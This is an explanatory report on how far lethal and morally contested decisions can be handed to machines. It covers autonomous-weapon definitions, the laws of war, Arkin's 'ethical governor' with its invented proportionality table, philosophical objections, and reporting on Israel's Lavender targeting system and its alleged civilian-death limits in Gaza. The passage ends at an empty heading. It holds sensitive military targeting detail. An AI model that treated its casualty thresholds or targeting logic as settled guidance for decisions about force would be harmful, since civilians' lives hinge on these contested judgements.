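# Human judgement versus full automation in high-stakes decisions: the use of force and other contested moral trade-offs

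## What is being delegated when a machine decides

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Navy has had one since 1980, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Machine learning and better sensors now let armed forces delegate more of the finding and choosing of targets to software, on land and near civilians. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much they should delegate. Courts and hospitals that use software have similar disputes. All of these disputes are about whether a machine may make a decision that trades one serious moral claim against another, or whether a person has to make it and answer for it.

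Suppose a commander learns that the enemy keeps rockets in a building at the edge of a town. The commander can order an air strike this afternoon, while a market across the street is open, or wait until midnight, when the market is empty, and risk the enemy moving the rockets first.

Much of what the commander needs to know is factual: whether the building is a weapons store, how many people are in the market, and how likely the enemy is to move the rockets before midnight. These questions have true answers whether or not anyone knows them, and better sensors and analysis help the commander get closer to them. How much risk to the shoppers is acceptable for the sake of destroying the rockets is an evaluative question, which can't be settled by observation alone.

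Suppose, to use invented numbers, everyone accepts that striking now will destroy the rockets and kill six civilians on average. Striking at midnight would kill one, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the rockets will be gone by then, in which case they will kill ten people on the commander's own side. Waiting therefore leads to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 expected deaths, against 6 for striking now, so a commander who counts every death equally waits. If each death on the commander's own side instead has a weight of *w*, the weighted total for waiting is 0.7 + 3*w*, which exceeds 6 when *w* is above roughly 1.8. The intelligence does not determine *w*, so two commanders with the same intelligence and the same arithmetic will give opposite orders if one counts all deaths equally and the other counts deaths on their own side double.

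In practice, fact and value are harder to separate than this. If software estimates a 90 per cent probability that the building is a weapons store, somebody still has to decide whether 90 per cent is high enough to justify a strike. That depends on how bad it would be to destroy a bakery, compared with leaving the rockets intact. Whoever sets the threshold is making a moral judgement, though they may think of it as an engineering decision.

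### What the laws of war require

The commander also works under international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight. Three of its rules matter most here. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage, so a building full of rockets qualifies but the market doesn't. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

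Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The test is what a commander could reasonably have foreseen, so a strike is not unlawful merely because it goes unexpectedly badly. Unlike the sum above, which minimises deaths, the rule requires the commander to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the rule gives no number for what counts as excessive.

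The third rule is the duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, warn people where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Waiting until midnight to spare the shoppers is one such precaution, and the commander must take it if it is feasible. Under the law, the commander must also judge whether waiting is still feasible when it carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the rockets.

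### How much of the decision the machine gets

Software can take over different parts of this work. A decision-support system proposes or ranks options, such as targets, while a person formally decides. It might identify the building, count the shoppers and recommend midnight. An autonomous weapon applies the force itself. A person is usually said to be in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they can watch the machine and stop it, and out of the loop if they have neither role.

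Official terms differ slightly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop. The directive still classes a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous when a human is on the loop, able to override it.

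These labels describe a weapon at a particular moment, and the right label can change quickly. An operator normally controls the Phalanx naval gun directly, but when more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than anyone could. That switch moves the operator from in the loop to, at best, on it. The War on the Rocks article *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive, uses this example and adds a harder one: a missile that searches for its target with computer vision after launch, where radio does not work. Nobody can recall it, so people are out of the loop from then on, even though a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired.

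Some drones can do more on their own than their users let them do. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission alone, and the company has advertised it as having an operator on the loop. In the field, an operator reportedly still makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Under the American definitions, whether the Altius is an autonomous weapon depends on how the unit operates it. The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons explained in September 2026 that the group's working description is instead based on what a system is capable of doing. By that test, the Altius would seem to qualify regardless of who makes the final call.

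Just Security also describes a case in which a drone swarm may stop being semi-autonomous in mid-flight. A brigade sends the swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because the commander has chosen a specific group of targets. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones now hunt for individual tanks that probably belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a person selected what they hit.

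Some governments have defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly than this section does. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compared twelve official definitions. France had described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that do not yet exist, and Britain had required a machine that understands "higher-level intent and direction". A government that defines them that way can renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns or is building. The definition at the head of this section is more useful for asking what people are delegating today because it includes weapons that already exist.

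*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO forces choose a target through a series of decisions that narrow a large pool of candidates. Political leaders decide which kinds of target are allowed. Analysts locate and describe candidates, reviewers check the intelligence and the law, commanders rank what is left, and the crew confirms that it has found the target on the list. A machine could in principle do each of these tasks, and armed forces already automate parts of many of them, though no existing system does the whole job. Decision-support software does most of this automated work. A person must still act on its output before a weapon is used, but Sari notes that automation can reduce that person's part to confirming what is on the screen. The term "decision support" therefore makes it clearer who formally decides than who or what chose the target.

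An operator who launches an autonomous weapon usually knows only the category of target, such as rocket launchers in a given area, and the weapon then finds the actual launcher. But the legal duty to verify applies to the actual object, so on Sari's reading nobody, including the commander, can fully meet it at launch. Proportionality comes after verification, because you cannot weigh the harm of hitting a launcher before you know which launcher it is and what is next to it. Sari reads the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation closely associated with these rules, as taking the opposite view, that the operator must complete the verification before launch.

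Someone who wants humans to do the weighing can answer that the operator should limit the weapon so tightly, in area, time and type of target, that any launcher it could find would be a lawful target. That looks achievable at sea but very hard in the town with the market. The former Pentagon official would stop talking about loops and ask for an informed human judgement before the use of force, which is a fair description of how armies have always used missiles. But if Sari is right, the operator would have to make that judgement before knowing enough to complete it.

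This is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the record of existing weapons. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The evaluative question rarely arises when no civilians are present. Decades of shooting down missiles are good evidence that a machine can be the right choice when speed matters, but they are little evidence of how it would weigh the lives of six shoppers against a store of rockets.

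### Why agreement on the facts is not enough

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) reserves the term "ethical problem" for cases where we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. Killing by AI can clearly be wrong, but whether it is permissible in certain circumstances is an ethical problem in this sense. The decisions considered in this report are contested trade-offs, meaning choices between serious moral claims on which informed, reasonable people still disagree once they agree on the facts.

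The weight *w* is the simplest source of such disagreement. Some people hold that a commander owes more to compatriots than to strangers, others that all civilians count equally. People may also disagree because the concepts are vague. "Excessive" has clear cases at both ends and many unclear ones between them, so two lawyers may accept the same rule but disagree about where "excessive" begins (the discussion of Lavender, a targeting system that Israel used in Gaza, covers how far experts differ). "Military advantage" is also vague, since it could mean the loss of these rockets or their contribution to the whole campaign.

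Some people reject the calculation itself, because it treats the deaths of the shoppers whom the commander would kill and the compatriots whom the enemy would kill later as the same kind of harm. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will say they are. Many others think that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death, and for them no value of *w* repairs the calculation. More data can narrow the factual disagreements, leaving the moral ones. Sometimes people who thought they differed in values find that they differed only about the facts.

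### Two ways to settle a question

Whether a machine can settle such a disagreement depends on what "settle" means. In the thin sense, settling a question means producing an answer, which any program or coin toss can do. In the fuller sense, the answer must also be justified and come from someone with the standing to give it. An answer can meet one of these requirements without the other. For example, a judge who gets a case wrong still had the standing to decide it. A surgeon who operates against a patient's will lacks that standing, even if the surgeon knows exactly which operation the patient needs.

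Suppose first that moral questions have right answers, as moral realists believe. A machine might then find them. It might even do better than people, since it can compare far more cases than a tired officer can, without fear or anger distorting the comparison. But it would be hard to know whether the machine was right, because nobody can check a judgement of proportionality the way a mathematician checks a proof. Engineers who train a system on human verdicts get a system that predicts human verdicts, and where people disagree, its output can match only some of them. Yet the verdicts of judges and generals can't be checked like a proof either. People assess them by their reasons and their consistency, and could assess a machine in the same way. Müller mentions an argument that critics apply a double standard when they demand explanations from machines that human decision-makers often cannot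 supply. Even a machine known to be right would face the surgeon's problem, which is that knowing the answer does not by itself give anyone the authority to impose it.

Suppose that at least some of these questions have no right answer. Then there is nothing for the machine to find, and someone or something must have the authority to choose. It takes a further argument to show that this must be a human. A parliament could fix *w* by vote and let software apply it, in which case people would have made the choice and the machine would only carry it out. Letting the software pick *w* is a much bigger step, and anyone who objects to it has to explain why a machine cannot be given that authority.

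### Three versions of the thesis

"Machines cannot settle such questions" is therefore at least three claims, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

On the competence version, machines judge badly. They mistake bakeries for weapons stores, miss the context, or weigh things in ways no sensible officer would. This is an empirical claim, and better machines could make it false. Taddeo and Blanchard make the same point about the legal principles: if a weapon fails to meet them now, a better one might, at least in theory. Machines should fairly be compared with real soldiers under fire, who also misidentify buildings. The claim can be tested against a design for a weapon with the laws of war written into its software, experiments that put language models through crises and moral dilemmas, and a mistaken strike on a school, made with people in the loop.

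The standing version is that machines, though they may judge well, lack the authority to make the decision, or that nobody can fairly answer for what they do. The second worry is called the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow explores in a thought experiment. Better engineering does not obviously help. Taddeo and Blanchard separate the legal requirements from the objection that a machine's decision to kill violates the dignity of the person it kills, which applies however sophisticated the machine is. An opponent can reply that the dead gain little from a human having made the decision, particularly if a machine would have spared them. The other cases that bear on this version are an Australian consultation, which raises the question of who should have a say, and the treaty negotiations in Geneva.

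On the no-answer version, some questions have no answer for even the best computer to find. The goals may conflict in a way that no formula can resolve, as critics of a court risk score discovered. The options may be on a par, which means that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang has turned this idea into a proposal for machine design. Or people may have to choose a number rather than discover it, as when officers set a limit on civilian deaths in advance. This version is the most fundamental, and it is awkward for both sides. If no fact makes one order the right one, the commander at the edge of the town has no right answer to find either, so anyone who wants a person to choose needs a reason that does not depend on people getting it right.

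## Arkin's ethical governor: the laws of war written into a weapon

Between 2007 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to run on an armed robot and block any attack that would break the laws of war. It is the most detailed attempt so far to automate the decision to kill, including its moral part. The U.S. Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM, though it was unclear whether or when the Pentagon meant to use the system. Arkin's team built a prototype and tested it on a simulated drone.

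Arkin called the software an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Other software flies the drone, finds targets and proposes attacks. The governor receives each proposal before it reaches the weapons, and either passes it on or blocks it.

### From target to trigger

The governor starts with the type of object the drone's sensors have identified, such as a combatant or a tank, and a number for how certain the identification is. Before the mission, people set the level of certainty that an attack requires, which is the same question the commander faces when deciding whether 90 per cent is enough to bomb what might be a bakery. If the certainty is below the required level, the drone holds its fire and can move to get a better look.

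Next the software checks a list of prohibitions. Most of these encode the laws of war, and changing one requires two-key permission. Engineers write each prohibition as a logical formula. The formula for cultural property, for instance, is true when the drone has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. If any formula is true, the governor blocks the attack. If the target is wounded or has surrendered, the software reclassifies it as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

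An attack must break no prohibition and must also fulfil an obligation. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops on a particular mission whom to attack and where. The drone leaves a lawful target alone if no order covers it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that a lethal action must be obligatory as well as permissible, which also makes it easier to tell who is responsible.

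The last step tests proportionality using a table that sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows low, levels 3 and 4 allow medium, and level 5 allows high. The team invented these entries for the demonstration. The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon could do so. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and destruction from the others, and keeps the least destructive one. If the estimated damage is within the table's limit, the drone fires. If not, the software tries a less effective weapon, and it calls off the attack if no weapon is acceptable.

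In one of the team's tests, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy is in a zone where the drone's orders require it to attack convoys, and the convoy's military necessity is level 2. The drone carries Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. In the team's made-up statistics, a bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy but can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a missile has a 20 per cent chance and can harm civilians up to 20 feet away.

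No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and an obligation requires it, so the software starts looking for a position from which to release the bomb. Some positions would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, and others would damage the apartment building, which is too much damage for a level 2 target. Eventually it finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor approves the bomb, though anyone in the taxi may die.

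Because the software starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result, it never evaluates the missile, which might have spared the taxi. It also searches over weapons and positions but not over time. The commander in the previous section could wait until midnight for the market to empty, but the governor would compare striking now with striking later only if it had already blocked the strike and sent the problem back for replanning. The duty to take precautions covers both the choice of weapon and the timing, so these are real gaps, though a programmer could probably close them.

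The table is different, because whoever fills it in has to decide whether destroying a level 2 convoy is worth the lives of the people in a taxi, well before anyone knows there will be a taxi. (Israel's army later set such limits as numbers of civilian deaths.) The governor applies a moral judgement that people have already made, much as software might apply a weight that a parliament had voted for. Officers and lawyers can therefore argue over the table calmly, in advance, and anyone with access can read it. But they have to make the judgement without knowing the particulars, and four grades of collateral damage leave out a great deal that a person on the scene might think important.

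### The human override

Before a mission, the operator must read an explanation of every obligation that authorises lethal force and tick a box to accept each one. The operator also sees what expert ethicists concluded about similar past missions.

During the mission, a person can override the governor and let the drone make a blocked attack. Arkin and colleagues take the idea from Michael Walzer, a philosopher of just war who discusses overriding the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". Walzer thinks a leader who does so must bear the guilt. In Arkin's design, the machine follows the law whatever the consequences, and only a human can make an exception, after being warned and explicitly accepting responsibility.

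The override fits awkwardly with the rest of Arkin's case, which is based on how badly people behave in war, because it lets one of those people unlock an attack that the software has classed as illegal. But the decision to use it can be clearly traced to a person, and a soldier's rifle has no such lock.

### Would machines be more humane soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects robots to behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly. The most persuasive reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may shoot because waiting to find out who is inside could be fatal. A robot can wait, because if the car is carrying a bomb, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

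Robots also feel no anger, fear or wish for revenge. They need not suffer from what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case where this probably played a part. Robots could have better sensors than people and combine reports from many sources faster. A robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and its presence might deter some crimes. The governor has the further advantage of consistency, since the same inputs and rules give the same result however long it has been deployed. But if the rules contained a mistake, every drone with that software would repeat it.

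Some of these advantages depend on what armies choose to build. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees armies will design robots to put civilians' lives ahead of the robots' own survival. An army with only a few expensive robots might well prefer that they shoot first.

For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies on a US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed, to save a comrade or to get important information, and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all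 noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Arkin gives some of the answers separately:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
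| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

At the survey's release, an official stressed that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated someone, and people probably under-report mistreatment, even anonymously.

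Still, the figures support Arkin's argument less than they seem to. They describe soldiers who search houses and deal with civilians every day. Drone pilots have no physical contact with civilians, so replacing them with machines would not prevent abuses such as kicking. The survey also did not measure how often troops attacked the wrong target or accepted too many civilian deaths, which are the mistakes the governor is supposed to prevent.

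Soldiers' conduct can also improve with training. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, evaluated a course of 60 to 90 minutes, built around clips from war films, that officers gave to a brigade in Iraq. The share of soldiers who reported needlessly damaging or destroying property fell from 13.6 per cent before the course to 5.0 per cent afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The course may not account for all of this change. The researchers compared separate samples of about 400 soldiers at different points in the deployment, and the second sample had heard the right answers from its own officers three or four months earlier. But if such a short course produced even half of the improvement, Arkin should compare robots with well-trained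 soldiers, not with the soldiers of 2006.

Arkin also cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Historians have since cast doubt on the number. Arkin mentions the study to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. But some people also survive because soldiers, including those capable of atrocities, are often reluctant to kill, and a drone that attacks whenever its obligations require it to lacks that reluctance.

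### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

When Arkin was writing, most objections to autonomous weapons were about faulty technology. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted objections that would hold however good the technology became and, preferably, would not also condemn driverless cars. They offered two in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015).

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reduces one objection to autonomous weapons to a short argument. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning it can be written down as a complete set of principles. Moral judgement is not codifiable, so no machine can exercise it. A conclusion about weapons requires a further premise, that only something capable of moral judgement may decide whom to kill.

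The philosopher John McDowell, following Aristotle, argued that moral judgement cannot be codified, because however subtle the code, cases would turn up "in which a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Another of Arkin's tests comes close to such a case. The drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Many people would also hesitate to attack, but because of the funeral rather than the landmark. If the same soldiers buried their friend in an open field, no prohibition shown in the test would protect them. An engineer could add a rule about funerals, but someone would then think of another case the rules missed, such as a wedding or soldiers carrying a wounded child to a doctor.

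McDowell may well be right, but that only means a machine running on rules will sometimes go wrong. Soldiers go wrong too, and armies give them rules of engagement because they don't want every private to rely on personal moral judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the hypothetical example of a soldier with sound judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, through slowness and factual mistakes, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. Sending the soldier instead of the machine would require a strong argument.

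The other premise, that a machine can have moral judgement only if somebody codifies it first, looks much weaker now than it did in 2015. Philosophical Disquisitions objected even then that machine learning can extract patterns from many sample cases without anyone stating the principles. Programs now translate text and recognise faces, although nobody has managed to write complete rules for either task. If moral judgement is a skill that people learn from examples and can't fully articulate, as McDowell's followers believe, then it is more like the tasks that learning systems do well than those that Arkin's formulas do well.

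Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, revive the argument and apply it to systems that learn. They hold that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot, and that these capacities must be uncodifiable, since otherwise engineers could code them in and probably would. But engineers don't code in most of what a learning system can do, so the uncodifiability of practical judgement doesn't establish that such systems lack it. They may lack it, but one would have to show that by looking at how they behave.

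Wood and Rebera point out that nobody, including the developers, can reliably trace how a large learned system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Arkin and colleagues kept this kind of machine learning out of the governor's ethical components because they wanted an operator to be able to read every rule before a mission and accept responsibility for it. An operator can't do that with a system that consists of billions of numbers. So a designer can choose rules that people can inspect, which will miss the funeral in the field, or a learned system that might detect the funeral but whose behaviour no one can fully check in advance. A designer could combine them by using Arkin's prohibitions to veto a learned system's decisions, but the prohibitions would still depend on the learned system to identify correctly what is on the ground.

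The philosopher Susanne Burri avoids the issue. According to the article *A case for “killer robots”*, she argued in 2018 that a robot does not have to be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander deploys it only where it can identify sufficient conditions for killing permissibly. Like the tight limits on area and type of target in the previous section, this works better at sea than in a town, where the commander would have to foresee everything that could make an attack wrong, which McDowell thought no one could do.

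### Does it matter why the killer kills?

The other objection from Purves and colleagues applies even to a machine that always picks the right target:

1. Those who kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Machines do not have such states.
4. Therefore a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it kills exactly the people whom a good soldier would kill.

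Machine learning doesn't help here, because a system could learn to imitate a good soldier perfectly without having a mind. Someone who believes a machine could be conscious will reject the third premise, but the first is more interesting.

Purves and colleagues support it with the examples of a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations and a racist soldier who goes to war out of hatred. Most people would find it disturbing to send these soldiers to war, even if they attacked only lawful targets, and more disturbing if a government made a policy of recruiting them. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons is wrong in a similar way. The idea has roots in the just war tradition, in which Augustine and others considered soldiers' motives as well as their actions.

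The people in the taxi, though, have a strong claim not to be killed without sufficient cause, and that anyone who attacks the convoy try to spare them. It is less clear that they have a claim on the attacker's motives. Suppose two pilots drop the same bomb from the same position, one reluctantly and the other with pleasure. The second is a worse person, but it's hard to say what extra wrong the people in the taxi have suffered. They would surely prefer a cruel pilot with an accurate bomb to a decent pilot with an inaccurate one.

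Some of the unease about the racist soldier is about what that soldier will do next. Someone who wants to kill people of a certain race is likely to kill unlawfully eventually, when no one is watching, and that is a good reason to keep such people out of an army whatever their record. That reason doesn't apply to a machine, which may have faults that testing missed but has no hidden hatred. Intentions also affect what kind of act an attack is, since aiming at civilians is worse than hitting them as a side effect. But this difference shows up in what the attack is directed at, so a prohibition can cover it.

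Two of the three philosophers have since conceded part of this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins note that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives favours the machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reasons are morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. On this view, only ideal troops would be preferable to the weapons on the basis of reasons alone.

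Purves and colleagues presented their objection as a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but not as grounds for an absolute ban. They said other reasons could outweigh it, for example if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accepted that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be better in that respect than an ordinary one, even though it would choose its victims without any reasons. That concession brings back the comparison of error rates they had hoped to avoid.

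Skerker and colleagues therefore try to base the objection on what the victim has agreed to. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked as part of an implicit contract with enemy soldiers, but only to agents who can understand the value of a human life. On their account, a machine cannot understand this because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so whoever sends a machine to kill soldiers breaks the contract.

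Unlike the argument from right reasons, this one at least gives the victim a complaint of their own. But it covers only combatants, and the version Skerker and colleagues set out covers only volunteers, so it leaves out the people in the taxi, who never agreed to any terms. It's also unclear why soldiers would insist on this term. A soldier might prefer an enemy machine that reliably accepts surrenders to an enemy human who understands the value of life but shoots surrendering soldiers anyway. Skerker and colleagues say they are trying to explain why many people find the idea of robots killing people grotesque, not to convince sceptics, and their argument is plausible as an explanation.

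### What better machines have changed

The governor assumes that the drone can identify its targets accurately. Arkin listed target identification, especially telling combatants from noncombatants, among the "daunting problems" that remained. Another was turning international law into a form that a machine could reason with.

Objections based on these problems applied to the machines of 2010. Language models can now read rules of engagement in plain English, so a programmer no longer has to translate each one into a formula. Neural networks have also made image recognition far better, and models that process images can report that the men in a picture are carrying a coffin. A machine could therefore notice a funeral even if nobody had written a rule about funerals. Whether it would give that fact the right weight is a separate question, and experiments with current models bear on it.

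Recognising things in war is harder than in photographs because the enemy hides and disguises itself. Whether a person is a lawful target can also depend on what they are doing and why, which may not be visible. Wood and Rebera describe a machine-learning system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. If the system only advises, a guard can check the video and see that the man has no weapon. If it controls a weapon, the man may be dead before anyone looks. Because the system is opaque, its users may have had no way of knowing when not to use it.

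Better perception also wouldn't change the threshold or the table. Perfect cameras on a drone would show exactly how many people were in the taxi, but someone would still have to decide how many such deaths the convoy was worth. Arkin's claim that machines would break the laws of war less often than soldiers do is easier to test now than it was in 2009, but the test would need error rates for both in the same situations. The survey from Iraq can't provide even the soldiers' rates, because it asked about attitudes and abuse rather than mistakes in targeting.

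## Lavender in Gaza: a limit on civilian deaths set in advance

Arkin's team made up the entries in its proportionality table for a demonstration. Israeli intelligence officers say the Israeli army set real limits in Gaza, deciding in advance how many civilians a strike could kill. They say the limit was higher for commanders than for low-ranking militants, and that software called Lavender helped supply the names of targets. The army denies that it ever approved such limits and says its critics misunderstand what Lavender is.

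### What the officers described

Abraham (2024) revealed the system in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers described how the army used it after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages.

Lavender looks for people who resemble known militants. According to Fortune (2024), it gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and the army treated those with high enough scores as suspected members of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Someone had to choose the cut-off, as with the building that might be a bakery. The list of suspects grew to as many as 37,000 names.

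The officers knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. If that rate held across the whole list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, some with loose ties to militants and some with none. In the early weeks, the army did not require officers to look at the intelligence behind a name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and got through dozens a day. At that pace, one person could check the whole list in just over five 40-hour weeks.

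The army often attacked these people at home at night, with their families present, because home was where it could find them most easily. It tracked them with another program, "Where's Daddy?", and struck once they had gone home.

The officers also said that the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill a junior militant, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024). For top-ranking commanders the limit could be more than 100, and the limits changed during the war, according to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*. Three of the officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on the junior militants whom Lavender had marked, to save its more expensive weapons. It did not bomb those who lived in high-rises, because killing them would have taken a more precise bomb, but it could kill everyone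 in a building of a few floors.

### A quota or a level of approval?

In November 2023, before Abraham's article on Lavender, the Israeli military acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a piece archived in the AI Incident Database. It has since described its software more modestly. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) call Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They say that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst has to examine the intelligence, an authorised officer has to approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The commander must assess proportionality for each strike, not for a category of strikes. The military updated this account in October 2026 and still maintains that Lavender does not select targets.

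*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) gave a similar figure for the limit. New York Times reporters had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for the article. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while the Hamas attack was still under way, military leaders gave mid-ranking officers the authority to endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. The IDF (2025) replied that such thresholds determine which commanders can approve a strike, not how many civilians they may kill. It added that it had never authorised a strike on a lone Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. Three officers also told the newspaper that some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The military said that it knew of no such cases and that they would have broken its rules.

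In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 soldiers and intelligence personnel with their faces and voices disguised. In the army's usage, "twenty NAZA" meant approval for up to 20 civilian deaths when killing one target, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). The film gives limits of 20 for junior operatives and 200 for senior commanders. One interviewee describes approval for a strike that the army expected to kill about 500 civilians.

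The military gave a ten-page response, reported in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026). The military said it had never planned a strike in which it expected anything close to 500 civilian deaths. It also said that no threshold of 200 had existed and that the actual thresholds were "much lower", but did not disclose them. According to the military, the interviewees generally knew only the early stages of targeting. The Guardian, which produced the film, said some had taken part in final authorisation.

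The claim about 500 deaths is the weakest of these. It comes from one interviewee, and the film offers no other support for it, as The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out. The figure of about 20 is better supported. Both +972 and The New York Times reported it, and in its reply to the newspaper, the military disputed what the number meant more than the number itself.

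Armies use casualty estimates to decide who must approve an attack. In a simplified example from New Hampshire Public Radio (2023), a lieutenant can order a strike expected to kill one civilian, but a major must approve one expected to kill ten, a colonel 100 and a general 1,000. An article in The Cipher Brief defends such thresholds as a precaution, because they leave riskier decisions to more experienced commanders. In JNS's *What NAZA really means before the order to strike*, a former Israeli officer says that the estimate was never a quota and recalls dozens of discussions about whether to approve, change, delay or cancel a strike. But the Gaza operations the officer mentions took place between 2008 and 2014, at a much slower pace.

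The same written order can serve as a rule about when to call a superior or as a permission to strike. Suppose a mid-ranking officer may approve any strike with up to 20 expected civilian deaths. If the officer regularly turns down strikes that would kill 12 people for the sake of a minor target, the limit only determines when to call a superior. It becomes a permission if the officer approves nearly everything below 20. The 20-second reviews suggest that some officers used it as a permission, unless someone later in the process made the judgement they skipped.

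Records of the strikes that commanders rejected even though they fell below the threshold would do much to settle this. Armies rarely publish even their casualty estimates, according to Arab News' *Can an Israeli film change the debate*.

### One limit, two strikes

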